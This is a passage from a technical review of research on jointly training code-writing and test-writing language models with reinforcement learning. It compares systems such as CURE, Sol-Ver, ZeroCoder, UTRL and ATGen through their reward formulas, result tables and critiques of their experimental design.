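It is harder to show that a better tester produces a better coder. *RLAnything* gives the most direct comparison, using a 7B coder and a separate 14B tester. Unlike CURE, it includes the generated tests in the coder's reward. Most of the coder's improvement on LiveBench came without training the tester. The coder's score rose from 31.3% to 38.8% with a fixed, untrained tester, and to 40.0% when the tester was also trained, which raised test accuracy from 27.8% to 73.3%. On LiveCodeBench and CodeContests,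 training the tester added only 0.3 and 0.7 points to the coder's score.

The three test accuracies in that comparison match those of ReasonFlux-Coder-14B to the decimal, so they may describe the same tester. If they do, they don't independently confirm CURE's results.

The coder also improved little when it was already strong. Wang and colleagues trained a third model, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, for 50 steps from Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering. Its unit-test accuracy rose by about 26 points on average, but its single-program accuracy rose by only 1.5 points and its best-of-16 accuracy by 1.8.

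Wang and colleagues changed the test reward for this model to favour shorter reasoning. Each test with an above-average reward gets a new score, the median length of such tests minus its own length. The remaining tests all get the same negative score. The method then rescales the scores so that positive and negative ones balance. Responses became about 35% shorter. But the number of wrong programs a test catches now affects only whether its reward is above average. About half of the above-average tests also get a negative score because they are longer than the median, although Wang and colleagues say they want good tests to keep positive scores.

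### Rewarding a coder with a frozen tester

A trained tester can also work with coders that were not part of its training. Liang and colleagues recommend freezing a tester before evaluating it, then trying it on new tasks and on programs from other model families. Wang and colleagues did a version of this by using ReasonFlux-Coder-4B to choose among 16 programs from older OpenAI models. Its tests gave accuracy 5.5 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's own tests and 1.8 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini's.

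*CURE* then used the frozen tester, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a coder, with rewards based on the tester's unit tests instead of ground-truth tests. After 150 steps, code accuracy, test accuracy and best-of-16 accuracy had improved about as much as in a run with ground-truth tests. The conference abstract describes this as reinforcement learning "even in the absence of any labeled supervision". That is true of the 150-step run, but the tester had already learned from ground-truth tests.

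The tester was also much better at writing code than the coder it rewarded, despite being smaller. ReasonFlux-Coder-4B solved 54.6% of CodeContests tasks per attempt, while the untrained 14B model solved 25.6%. Some of the success may therefore come from transferring a stronger model's knowledge to the coder. The comparison doesn't include a run with tests from the untrained Qwen3-4B, which would have shown how much CURE's training contributed.

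Training with a frozen tester is also a less demanding trial of generated rewards than training with one that keeps learning. The frozen tester's errors stay the same, so the worst the coder can do is learn to exploit them, and it has only 150 steps to do so. If both models learn from each other without ground-truth tests, the coder's programs help determine which tests count as correct, and those tests determine which programs earn reward. For example, if most of the coder's programs fail to remove duplicates, the tester can earn reward for expecting 5 from [5, 5, 3], which then reinforces the coder's mistake. A frozen tester may make the same mistake, but it can't learn it from the coder. Wang and colleagues leave training without any labelled data to future work.

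## Can coder and tester learn from agreement alone?

Without the ground-truth tests that CURE relies on, a training system has to treat agreement between generated programs and generated tests as a sign that both are correct. Some researchers have collected programs and tests that agree, then trained a model on them. Others use agreement as a reward during training.

### Training on pairs that agree

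Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, built a system called Sol-Ver in which a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes everything, including the tasks. The model reads a snippet of open-source code and a sample problem from a benchmark's training set, and writes a new Python problem inspired by them. This produced 103,280 problems. Each round of training then has six steps:

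1. The model writes several programs for each problem.
2. It lists the cases that the function should handle and writes inputs for them.
3. It works out the expected output for each input several times, reasoning step by step, and the most common answer wins.
4. The system picks tests that exercise as many branches of the code as possible and have varied expected outputs. If every expected output were True, a function that always returns True would pass.
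5. The system runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes all of them, it treats that program and the tests as correct. Otherwise it drops the problem.
6. The model trains on the agreeing programs and tests, first by imitating them and then by learning to prefer them to rejected ones.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of better and worse answers. For a problem $P$, let $C^+$ be a program that passed all the tests and $C^-$ one that failed. Training minimises

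$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(C^+\mid P)}{\pi_0(C^+\mid P)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(C^-\mid P)}{\pi_0(C^-\mid P)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ is the probability under the model before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the model makes $C^+$ more likely relative to $C^-$. For tests, the rejected answer is an expected output that lost the vote. If most attempts give 3 for [5, 5, 3] and a program returns 3, the model learns to prefer 3 to 5. But if most attempts give 5, a program that doesn't remove duplicates will return 5 too, and the coder and tester will both learn the mistake.

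Sol-Ver gathers a whole batch of pairs and trains on it before generating new ones. It is therefore iterative preference training rather than online reinforcement learning, which rewards the current model's answers at every step.

In the first round, only 45% of the examples produced an agreeing pair. Even with step-by-step reasoning and voting, the untrained model's tests passed on the correct solution for only 31.4% of MBPP tasks. When Lin and colleagues used these tests to choose among several sampled programs, the share of tasks solved fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. They attribute the drop to the tests, but sampling may also have contributed. The 38.6% comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and sampled programs are often somewhat worse. Choosing at random from the same samples would have shown how much of the drop came from sampling.

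Tests this weak can still produce useful training data because Sol-Ver can discard a problem, whereas a selector has to choose a program for every task. The strictness of the filter matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues varied the share of tests that a preferred program had to pass, and measured code accuracy after the first round:

| Required share of tests | Preference pairs | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
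|---|---|---|---|
| more than 0% | 25,525 | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| more than 50% | 20,457 | 37.0% | 25.8% |
| more than 75% | 13,158 | 40.8% | 26.2% |
| 100% (Sol-Ver) | 12,525 | 40.8% | 26.0% |

The loosest filter doubled the data, but the model scored lower on MBPP after training than before. Requiring code to pass more than three quarters of the tests worked about as well as requiring it to pass all of them.

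The scores changed over three rounds as follows. Test accuracy is the share of expected outputs the model gets right when the benchmark supplies the inputs, so it doesn't measure how well the model chooses inputs.

| | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, code | 38.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| MBPP, test accuracy | 42.7% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, code | 18.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
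| LiveCodeBench, test accuracy | 20.1% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. On LiveCodeBench, imitation alone raised code accuracy to 24.9%. The starting model seems to have been the base version of Llama, which isn't trained to follow instructions. Some of this early gain may therefore have come from learning what an answer should look like.

The tests kept improving on some tasks. One problem asks for the number of whole minutes in a number of seconds. For an input that adds up to 3,781 seconds, the test's expected output was 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and 63, the right answer, after the third. But later rounds raised code accuracy by only 0.2 points on MBPP and 1.3 on LiveCodeBench, so better tests did not set off a continuing cycle of better code.

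### Turning agreement into a reward

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tried a simple online version. A 3-billion-parameter model writes a programming problem with five tests, then tries to solve it. The program's reward is the share of tests it passes. The problem and its tests earn a reward of 1 if the program passes some tests but not all, which should favour problems of moderate difficulty. Accuracy on 123 Codeforces problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three training runs.

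This rule also rewards wrong tests. If a correct program passes four good tests and fails a wrong one, the problem looks moderately difficult and earns the full reward, while the program loses a fifth of its reward. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from better programming. In the same paper's algebra experiment, rewarding only correct formatting produced 11 of the 16 points gained. The coding experiment had no such control.

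ZeroCoder, the system that Fan and colleagues tried with three selectors, has more protection against bad tests. A single model alternates between coder and tester, writing eight programs and eight sets of tests per problem. Before training, a filter removes problems whose passing matrix contains too little information. It measures this by the matrix's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others.

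The matrix has rank 0 if no program passes any test and rank 1 if every program passes every test. For the five programs in the second-largest-value example, the rank is 4, because A and B have identical rows and the four distinct rows are linearly independent. ZeroCoder keeps problems whose matrix has a rank of at least 2.

The filter needs no labels, but it discards most of the data. Of 5,000 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, it kept between 990 and 1,396, depending on the model. The rank was 0 for about half of the problems, perhaps partly because the prompts don't match. The tester is told to write assert statements, which call a function, while the coder is told to write a program that reads typed input whenever the task doesn't name a function.

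During training, the coder's reward depends only on whether the selector picks its program. The full reward for a test is

$$r = a + \lambda m + f$$

As before, $a$ is 1 if a program drawn at random from the selected ones passes the test and 0 otherwise. A mutation tool makes slightly altered copies of that program, called mutants, and $m$ is the share of them that fail the test. The term $f$ is −1 if the test cannot run and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ rises smoothly from 1 to 1.5 over training, so that the tester learns to write valid tests before the pressure to catch subtle errors increases.

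For example, suppose the selector has picked this correct program:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    first = second = float("-inf")
    for x in xs:
        if x > first:
            first, second = x, first
        elif second < x < first:
            second = x
    return second
```

Suppose the tool makes three mutants. The first changes `x > first` to `x >= first`, the second changes `x > first` to `x < first`, and the third changes `x < first` to `x <= first`. Only the second mutant fails the weak test, [1, 2, 3] with expected output 2, while all three fail the better test, [5, 5, 3] with expected output 3. The weak test earns 1.33 at the start of training and 1.5 by the end, while the better test earns 2 at the start and 2.5 by the end.

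The published formula would reward wrong tests that every program fails. Every mutant fails such a test too, so it would get $m=1$ and, by the end of training, as much reward as the weak but correct test. The actual code probably withholds this credit. The paper's evaluation uses the same formula for mutation scores, and by that formula a tester with 17.5% accuracy should score above 80%. Fan and colleagues report 3.0% for such a tester, which makes sense only if wrong tests get no credit.

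CURE updates the coder and tester in the same step, so the second update uses answers generated before the first update changed the model. ZeroCoder avoids this by updating the coder at one step and the tester at the next, generating new programs and tests each time.

### What co-training added

Fan and colleagues trained three models for 150 steps each. The scores below are percentages averaged over six groups of problems: MBPP, LiveCodeBench, CodeForces and the three difficulty levels of APPS. With full supervision, reference solutions and ground-truth tests determine the rewards.

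| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Coder only, fixed generated tests | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Coder only, fresh tests from an untrained tester role | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| Co-training without labels (four selector settings) | 18.8–20.2 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.1–39.8 |
| Co-training with ten labelled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
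| The same without the mutation reward | 19.2 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Full supervision | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

Training only the coder on generated tests made all three models slightly or considerably worse, whereas co-training improved them with every selector. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tester's improvement, since an untrained tester misses the subtler mistakes that an improving coder still makes. In their example task, grouping consecutive duplicates in a list, the untrained model tests a single element and an ordinary list. The trained model also tests the empty list, which crashes carelessly written programs.

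The comparison with coder-only training doesn't isolate this effect, because it also changes how the coder earns its reward. In the coder-only runs, a program has to pass every generated test, so a single wrong test can deny a correct program its reward. The untrained 7B model's tests were 69.1% accurate on MBPP. If errors were independent, eight such tests would all be correct about 5% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on hard tasks. ZeroCoder's selectors, by contrast, tolerate wrong tests. The paper doesn't include a run with a selector and an untrained tester, which would have separated the two effects.

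Removing the mutation reward is a cleaner comparison, because the filter, the selector and the labelled problems stay the same. For the 7B model, this cut the score from 42.2 to 35.3, erasing nearly all of the gain from co-training. The smaller models lost 1.9 and 2.5 points. So learning to agree with the selected programs is not enough for the tester. The mutation reward is slow to compute, though. A training step with the 7B model took 574 seconds, of which making and running mutants took 205, running the programs on the tests took 273, and generating the programs and tests took only 32.

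The 7B model reached 39.8 with only one of the four selector settings, and without labels there would have been no way to know which one to choose. The four settings average 36.9, which is 2.2 points above the untrained model's 34.7. Small groups of problems also have a large effect on the score. Six more correct answers on the 60 introductory APPS problems account for a third of the best setting's 5.1-point gain.

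Results probably vary by several points from run to run. When Fan and colleagues added rewards from ten labelled problems to the setting that had scored 39.8, the score fell to 37.1. Ten correct labels are unlikely to do harm, so the drop is more likely due to chance. With the same ten problems, the four fixed settings scored between 35.0 and 37.4. The version that reached 42.2 also used the labels to retune B4 before every step, to counter selector drift. It beat the fixed settings on all three models, so its lead is less likely to be due to chance.

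With ten labelled problems, co-training came within about one point of full supervision on each model. This is good evidence that generated tests can replace most ground-truth tests in short training runs. But full supervision added only 3.6, 5.0 and 8.5 points in these runs, so matching it was not very hard. Without labels, the average selector setting achieved about two fifths of the supervised gain for the 1.5B model, three quarters for the 4B model and a quarter for the 7B model.

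The experiments used only short Python problems, with answers of at most 2,048 tokens, and models far weaker than current ones, so they don't cover stronger coders or large software projects. A stronger coder makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be those its tester shares. In a large project, running every program on every test and mutant would take much more compute.

### Voting on outputs

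No one seems to have published an independent replication of Sol-Ver or ZeroCoder. Several later projects have trained models on a simpler form of agreement, in which programs are run on the same inputs and their outputs are counted as votes. This method doesn't require anyone to write expected outputs, so it has no tester to train.

In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs whose outputs matched the majority's on LiveCodeBench's own test inputs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on half of the benchmark, and accuracy on the other half rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, with a standard error of about 3 points on each figure. When they trained on the whole benchmark, single-program accuracy rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%, but the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%. The model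 became more consistent without learning to solve new tasks. The researchers attribute this to programs agreeing on wrong outputs, which training then reinforces.

Sampling more programs doesn't solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives bounds for questions with two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$, the majority of $m$ independent samples is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$, but if each is right with probability $\tfrac12-\gamma$, the majority is wrong with probability at least $1-e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. With 256 samples, the majority is wrong at most 0.6% of the time for a model that is right 60% of the time, and at least 99.4% of the time for a model that is right 40% of the time.

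Training then amplifies whichever answer the model already favored. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards that come from a model's own confidence or majority answers. Performance consistently rose at first and later fell. The timing of the decline depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and less on engineering choices. Running code adds some outside information, since a program that crashes cannot earn a reward through the model's confidence alone. But in Sol-Ver and ZeroCoder the expected outputs still come from the model, so the same risk applies when programs and tests agree on a wrong answer.

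Agreement identifies bad programs more reliably than good ones. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write about ten inputs per LiveCodeBench problem and measured how often each program's output matched the most common one. Of the programs that always matched, 44.2% were still wrong, compared with about 74% of all programs. Of those that matched on at most half of the inputs, 92.0% were wrong.

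Xu and colleagues therefore changed the training rule. They rank 16 programs by agreement, ignore the top half and make the programs in the bottom half less likely. They also penalise the model if its choices become too random. Rewarding agreement directly raised accuracy only from 26.0% to 27.8%, and lowered the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts from 34.4% to 30.9%. With the new rule, these figures rose to 36.7% and 46.3%. The model trained on the statements of the same LiveCodeBench problems used to measure these results, without their tests, but its accuracy on the separate CodeContests benchmark also rose, from 25.1% to 42.1%. ZeroCoder, by contrast, gives positive rewards to the programs its selector picks. Rewarding them less, or only penalising the rest, might make it more robust.

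Some evidence from mathematics also favours training a checker. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes a model that learns both to solve problems and to verify solutions, starting from majority answers. It did 4 to 6% better than label-free methods that train only the solver. As in ZeroCoder, the improving checker is meant to stop the solver from growing more confident in the same errors.

Part of the benefit of co-training is available without changing the model. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 16 programs and 16 tests per problem, then revise both for up to five rounds. The system replaces programs that fail every test, rewrites tests that few programs pass, and repairs programs using tests that most of the others pass. Over four benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of the final chosen program from 22.1% to 33.2%. CURE's 7B model, which was trained with ground-truth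 tests, scored 32.9% in the same comparison. Applying the revision procedure to that model raised its score to 38.6%, so the gains from the two methods partly add up.

Hu and colleagues expect such a loop to work only for models of intermediate ability on a given task. If the model is too weak, its tests are so inaccurate that passing more of them no longer indicates a better program, and the reward margin is zero or negative. If the model is very strong, nearly all programs and tests already agree, and revising them mostly adds noise. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, average accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 68.2%, although it rose from 39.3% to 50.0% on CodeForces, the hardest of the four benchmarks.

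## What changes when the tester is rewarded for breaking the code?

In Sol-Ver and ZeroCoder, the coder and the tester both earn reward when programs and tests agree. In a competitive scheme, the coder earns reward when its program passes a test, and the tester earns reward when the program fails. This removes the incentive to write easy tests. But a failure alone doesn't show whether the program or the test is wrong, so most competitive schemes rely on a trusted program or trusted tests to decide.

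### Two objectives on one example

A cooperative tester earns reward for separating correct programs from wrong ones. CURE uses this kind of reward, and *ExecCritic* (2026) applies it to patches in large code repositories. A competitive tester instead earns reward whenever the coder's current program fails.

In the second-largest-value example, program A is correct, and program C sorts the list without removing duplicates. Under CURE's rule for this pair, the cooperative reward below is 1 if A passes and C fails, −1 if A fails and C passes, and 0 otherwise.

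| Test | Cooperative reward | Competitive reward if the coder writes C | Competitive reward if the coder writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 5, 3] gives 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [1, 2, 3] gives 2 (weak) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [5, 5, 3] gives 5 (wrong) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| [6, 1, 4] gives 1 (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

While the coder writes C, the two objectives give the same reward to both correct tests. Once the coder writes A, the objectives conflict. No correct test can make A fail, so a competitive tester can earn reward only by writing wrong tests, which the cooperative rule never rewards.

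Checking tests against a trusted reference solution removes this conflict. Let $v$ be 1 if the test is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be 1 if the current program fails it and 0 otherwise. Under pure competition, the tester's reward is $f$. A system that first runs the test on the reference solution can use $vf$ instead, so wrong tests get no reward. A correct program fails exactly the wrong tests, so $f = 1-v$ and $vf = v(1-v) = 0$. Every test in the group then gets the same reward, so the tester learns nothing from correct programs.

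### UTRL trains two models in turns

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026) present UTRL in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with two copies of Qwen3-4B, one as coder and one as tester, and uses 15,249 programming tasks from the TACO collection, each with a reference solution. The tester first learns against a frozen coder, and then the coder learns against the frozen tester.

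The tester sees only the task and writes a suite of about 12 tests. Most of its reward depends on how many wrong programs the suite exposes. The coder writes eight programs, and the system drops every test that the reference solution fails. With $B_{l,k}=1$ if program $l$ passes test $k$, the discrimination reward is

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{l=1}^{8}\Big(1-\prod_{k:\,v_k=1} B_{l,k}\Big)$$

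This is the share of programs that fail at least one correct test. The formula printed in the paper has $1-B_{l,k}$ in place of $B_{l,k}$, which would count programs that pass at least one test, but the paper's worked example matches the version above.

A smaller validity reward encourages correct tests. For a suite of $n$ tests,

$$R_{\text{val}} = \frac{\sum_k v_k}{\max(n,\,12)}, \qquad R = 0.85\,R_{\text{disc}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{val}}$$

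If nine of 12 tests are correct and together they expose five of the eight programs, the suite earns 0.85 × 0.625 for discrimination plus 0.15 × 0.75 for validity, or about 0.64. The validity denominator is at least 12, so the tester can't earn the full validity reward with one or two trivial tests. A second test that exposes the same programs adds nothing to the discrimination reward, so the tester benefits from writing varied tests. CURE can't reward variety because it scores each test separately.

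The coder's reward is the share of correct tests that its code passes. The reference solution therefore determines which tests count for both models, which is why Liang and colleagues describe UTRL as still depending on a reference.

To measure the tester, Lee and colleagues sampled 32 programs for each of 945 TACO tasks and chose the one that passed the most generated tests. They then checked that program against the ground-truth tests (about 202 per task). The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the chosen program was correct.

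| Tests written by | Programs from Qwen3-8B | Programs from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, no selection | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate ground-truth tests | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with UTRL | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with UTRL | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| Ground-truth tests | 20.3 | 24.2 |

The trained 4B tester beat GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, and the benefit carried over to LiveCodeBench. There, using the tester's tests to choose among Qwen3-4B's sampled programs raised accuracy from 55.2% to 59.9%, compared with 58.3% for GPT-4.1's tests. After training, the tester also ranked programs much as the ground-truth tests do, with a rank correlation of 0.79, up from 0.53.

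Lee and colleagues also compared UTRL with CURE. Following CURE's set-up, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 CodeContests tasks, then used the resulting tester to choose among Qwen3-8B's programs for TACO. It picked a correct program on 14.1% of tasks, compared with 9.7% for CURE's tester. This suggests that reference solutions help, but UTRL also rewards whole suites instead of single tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reference solutions. It also doesn't show whether competition helps, because UTRL's tester trained only against an untrained coder.

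UTRL's coder solved 15.3% of the TACO tasks per attempt. The same model reached 15.9% when rewarded using ground-truth tests, and stayed below 12% when rewarded using tests from GPT-4o. So a coder can learn nearly as much from a trained tester as from ground-truth tests, if a reference solution is used to remove the tester's incorrect tests.

### ATGen trains only the tester

*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also describes its training as adversarial, but it trains only the tester, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The coder's programs come from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose weights stay fixed.

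The tester reads a task and a buggy program, then writes one test. It can earn three equally weighted rewards. The first is for using the right format. The second, output accuracy, requires a reference solution to return the test's expected output. The third, attack success, requires the buggy program to fail the test, and it counts only if the expected output is right. A correct test that misses the bug therefore still earns two of the three rewards.

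To keep the task difficult, ATGen looks for programs that the tester cannot yet expose:

1. The tester writes a test for a buggy program.
2. If the test exposes the bug, the system samples new programs from GPT-4o-mini, which sees only the task description.
3. The system keeps a program that passes the new test but fails at least one human-written test.
4. This program replaces the old one in the tester's training data.

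If the tester exposes C with [5, 5, 3], the search might then find program D, which passes that test but fails on negative numbers. The tester then has to generate a test that includes negative numbers.

The human-written tests ensure that the replacement is wrong. Since every program in the tester's training data has a bug, the competitive and cooperative objectives never conflict there. But the tester is not trained on correct programs, which it will have to handle when someone uses it to choose among candidates.

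Li and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking GPT-4o-mini to plant subtle bugs. The tester trained on these bugs exposed 32.7% of buggy programs, compared with 36.2% for the one trained on naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that planted bugs differ too much from real ones.

The main evaluation used 911 buggy programs. The attack rate is the percentage of them that the tester exposed with a correct test.

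| 7B tester, unless noted | Output accuracy | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 14.4 |
| UTGen | 31.8 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo, for comparison | 41.2 | 23.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of buggy programs | 71.6 | 34.0 |
| The same, with a search for every program | 75.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, with a search only after a successful attack | 74.4 | 37.0 |

Prasad and colleagues built the earlier tester, UTGen, by adding bugs to correct programs and training a model to imitate tests that expose those bugs.

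Li and colleagues also changed the reward to see whether the tester could find more bugs. They rewarded inputs that would expose the bug, even if the tester predicted the wrong output. The share of such inputs rose from about 47% to 62.6%, but output accuracy fell from 65.6% to 44.7%, and the attack rate stayed at 30%. Prasad and colleagues found the same trade-off.

The finished ATGen tester is also useful for training a coder. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct became a better coder with rewards from the frozen ATGen tester than with rewards from UTGen. Because the tester didn't adapt to the coder, this experiment is closer to CURE's frozen-tester run than to adversarial training in which both models learn.

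### Judging failures without a reference solution

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids wrong expected outputs by having the tester write only inputs. A program fails if it crashes or runs out of time. In the running example, ACE would miss C's mistake on [5, 5, 3], because C runs normally and returns 5. ACE could catch a program that is too slow for a list of a million numbers.

ACE trains both roles using one shared model, with a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each. It uses rounds of imitation and preference training, without online reinforcement learning. An input counts as good if some programs survive it and others fail, and as bad if all survive. If all fail, ACE discards the input as probably invalid. This rule can still let invalid inputs through. For example, the list [5] has no second-largest value, but C crashes on it while a program that tracks two running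 maximums may return negative infinity, so the rule could count the input as good. ACE is also meant to discard inputs that break the task's rules, which would exclude [5] if the check works.

The coder learns from programs that pass at least 80% of the task's ground-truth tests and survive at least 30% of the generated inputs. The loop needs no ground-truth code, as the abstract states, but it still needs ground-truth tests to select these programs.

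After five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests and from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench. ACE also beat CURE's ReasonFlux-Coder-4B on both benchmarks, but that comparison is doubtful because Huang and colleagues report 24.0% for ReasonFlux-Coder-4B on CodeContests, while Wang and colleagues reported 54.6% in the CURE paper. The two papers may use different problems and settings, but a gap of about 30 points is very large for the same model.

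*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains only a coder, after the tests are finished. To build the tests, the researchers collected 64 programs per problem from eight open-weight models. They then prompted a language model to write new tests in three rounds, each time showing it five of the programs and their results.

The two prompts resemble the two objectives. One asks for tests likely to break the best programs. The other shows five programs with similar results and asks for tests that some of them pass and others fail. Filtering removed tests that repeated another test's pattern of passes and failures, and it kept more of the tests from the second prompt.

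EvolveCoder doesn't use a trusted program to check its tests' expected outputs. Its filter treats a test as probably wrong if fewer than 10% of the programs pass it. With 64 programs, it drops any test that six or fewer pass, even if the test is correct. It keeps a wrong test if seven or more programs make the matching error. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* also describes writing tests against stored wrong programs, but it targets only programs that are nearly correct.

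### Does competition create its own curriculum?

A curriculum orders training from easy to hard. According to several of these papers, competition produces one automatically. Better tests force the coder to improve, and the coder's subtler bugs then force the tester to improve. Wang and colleagues call this a "natural curriculum" in the Code-A1 paper. The full cycle requires both models to learn and each to train against the other's improved version, which not all of the systems allow. The table includes TCS, the system from *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*.

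| System | What learns | Programs the tester faces | What decides that a program is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTRL | Tester and coder, in turns | From the untrained coder, then from the trained one | Reference solution |
| ATGen | Tester | Selected from a fixed coder's samples | Reference solution and human-written tests |
| TCS | One model in both roles | Wrong programs from recent training steps | Reference solution and ground-truth tests |
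| ACE | One model with two adapters | New programs in each round | Survival of other programs; ground-truth tests select the coder's data |
| EvolveCoder | Coder, after the tests are finished | 64 stored programs | Pass rate among those programs |

UTRL gives the clearest evidence that the tester faces a harder opponent as the coder trains. After its first training stage, the tester found faults in 62.6% of the untrained coder's programs, but in only 37.5% once the coder had trained against it. The coder's accuracy on TACO rose from about 7 or 8% to 15.3%, so correct programs can explain only about 8 of the 25 points if both measurements cover the same tasks. The rest of the drop comes from wrong programs that pass the generated tests. These programs may be nearly correct, as the curriculum argument predicts, or the coder may have learned which cases this tester tends to overlook.

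The tester then recovered to 44.7% in its second stage. Its new tests were also better for choosing programs, raising accuracy on Qwen3-8B's samples from 13.8% to 14.9%, and by 0.5 to 1.4 points for three other coders. But Lee and colleagues also raised the learning rate fivefold for this stage and trained for 170 steps instead of 50. To show that the harder opponent caused the gain, they would need to continue training against the old coder at the higher rate. A third round did not notably improve the discrimination reward, though they think a larger tester might keep improving.

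Most of UTRL's gain came from teaching the tester to write correct tests, which needed no opponent. When the tester chose among Qwen3-8B's samples, its choice was correct on 9.8% of tasks before training and 13.1% after training with a reward for validity alone. That is 3.3 of the total gain of 5.1 points. The discrimination reward added 0.7 points, and the second stage added 1.1, or about ten of the 945 tasks.

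ATGen's results suggest the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning on fixed buggy programs raised the 7B tester's attack rate by 19.7 points. The search for harder programs added between 0.6 and 3.0 points for the 7B tester, and 1.0 or 2.4 points for the 3B tester. With 911 test programs, each attack rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller gains could easily be noise.

The best 7B tester's results don't show that training on harder programs taught it to find subtler bugs. If it had, the largest gains should appear on the hardest programs. Li and colleagues divided the 911 programs into three equal groups by how easily an untrained model exposed their bugs. The tester gained 3.3 points on the easy group, 3.0 on the medium group and 2.6 on the hard group. The hard group had the largest relative gain because it started from only 18.4%.

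The search also has trouble finding harder programs, because a coder with fixed weights can produce only the mistakes it already makes. With up to ten attempts per program, 17.1% of the programs were adversarial. Thirty attempts raised this only to 23.7%, while the tester's output accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

Competitive training is also hard to start. In the TCS experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded only for counterexamples (correct tests that break a wrong program) received almost no reward for many steps. TCS therefore follows a hand-set order, rewarding correct tests first and switching to counterexamples when about 75% of tests are correct.

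After both stages, the 7B version of TCS chose a correct program on 35.4% of TACO tasks, using only its own tests. A model that had imitated a fixed set of adversarial tests did so on 27.3%. The paper attributes the gap to online training that follows the coder's current mistakes. But the comparison also switches from imitation to reinforcement learning, and that switch accounts for most of the gain in ATGen.

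ACE's ablations suggest that training the tester helps, but they are hard to interpret. Replacing the trained tester's inputs with ones from an untrained generator lowered CodeContests accuracy from 34.8% to 30.7%. Keeping the adversarial prompt but skipping the tester's preference training lowered it to 24.9%. Neither version trains its tester, so tester training can't explain the 5.8-point difference between them. The full system also scores 34.8% in the ablations but 46.7% in the main results, apparently with the same model and benchmark. Accuracy levelled off after four or five rounds.

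UTRL doesn't show whether the coder benefits from tests that adapt to it, because its coder trained against a frozen tester. In EvolveCoder, training on later rounds of tests raised the coder's average score from 46.6 to 49.0. But the number of tests per problem also rose from 11 to 35, and Ruan and colleagues didn't compare these results with training on 35 tests written in one round.

In Code-A1, a 1.5B coder averaged 56.95 when trained against a tester that was learning at the same time, and 56.75 when trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished tester. Adapting the tests to the coder during training therefore added only 0.2 points. Competition may still have improved the quality of the fixed tests, since the tester that wrote them was trained by competing with a coder.

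## Should one model write both code and tests?

Code-A1 trains two models, while CURE, Sol-Ver and ZeroCoder use a single model for both roles. A single model takes fewer computing resources, since each extra model needs memory for its own weights and training. Wang and colleagues trained Code-A1 on eight GPUs, apparently four per model, while their one-model baseline used all eight.

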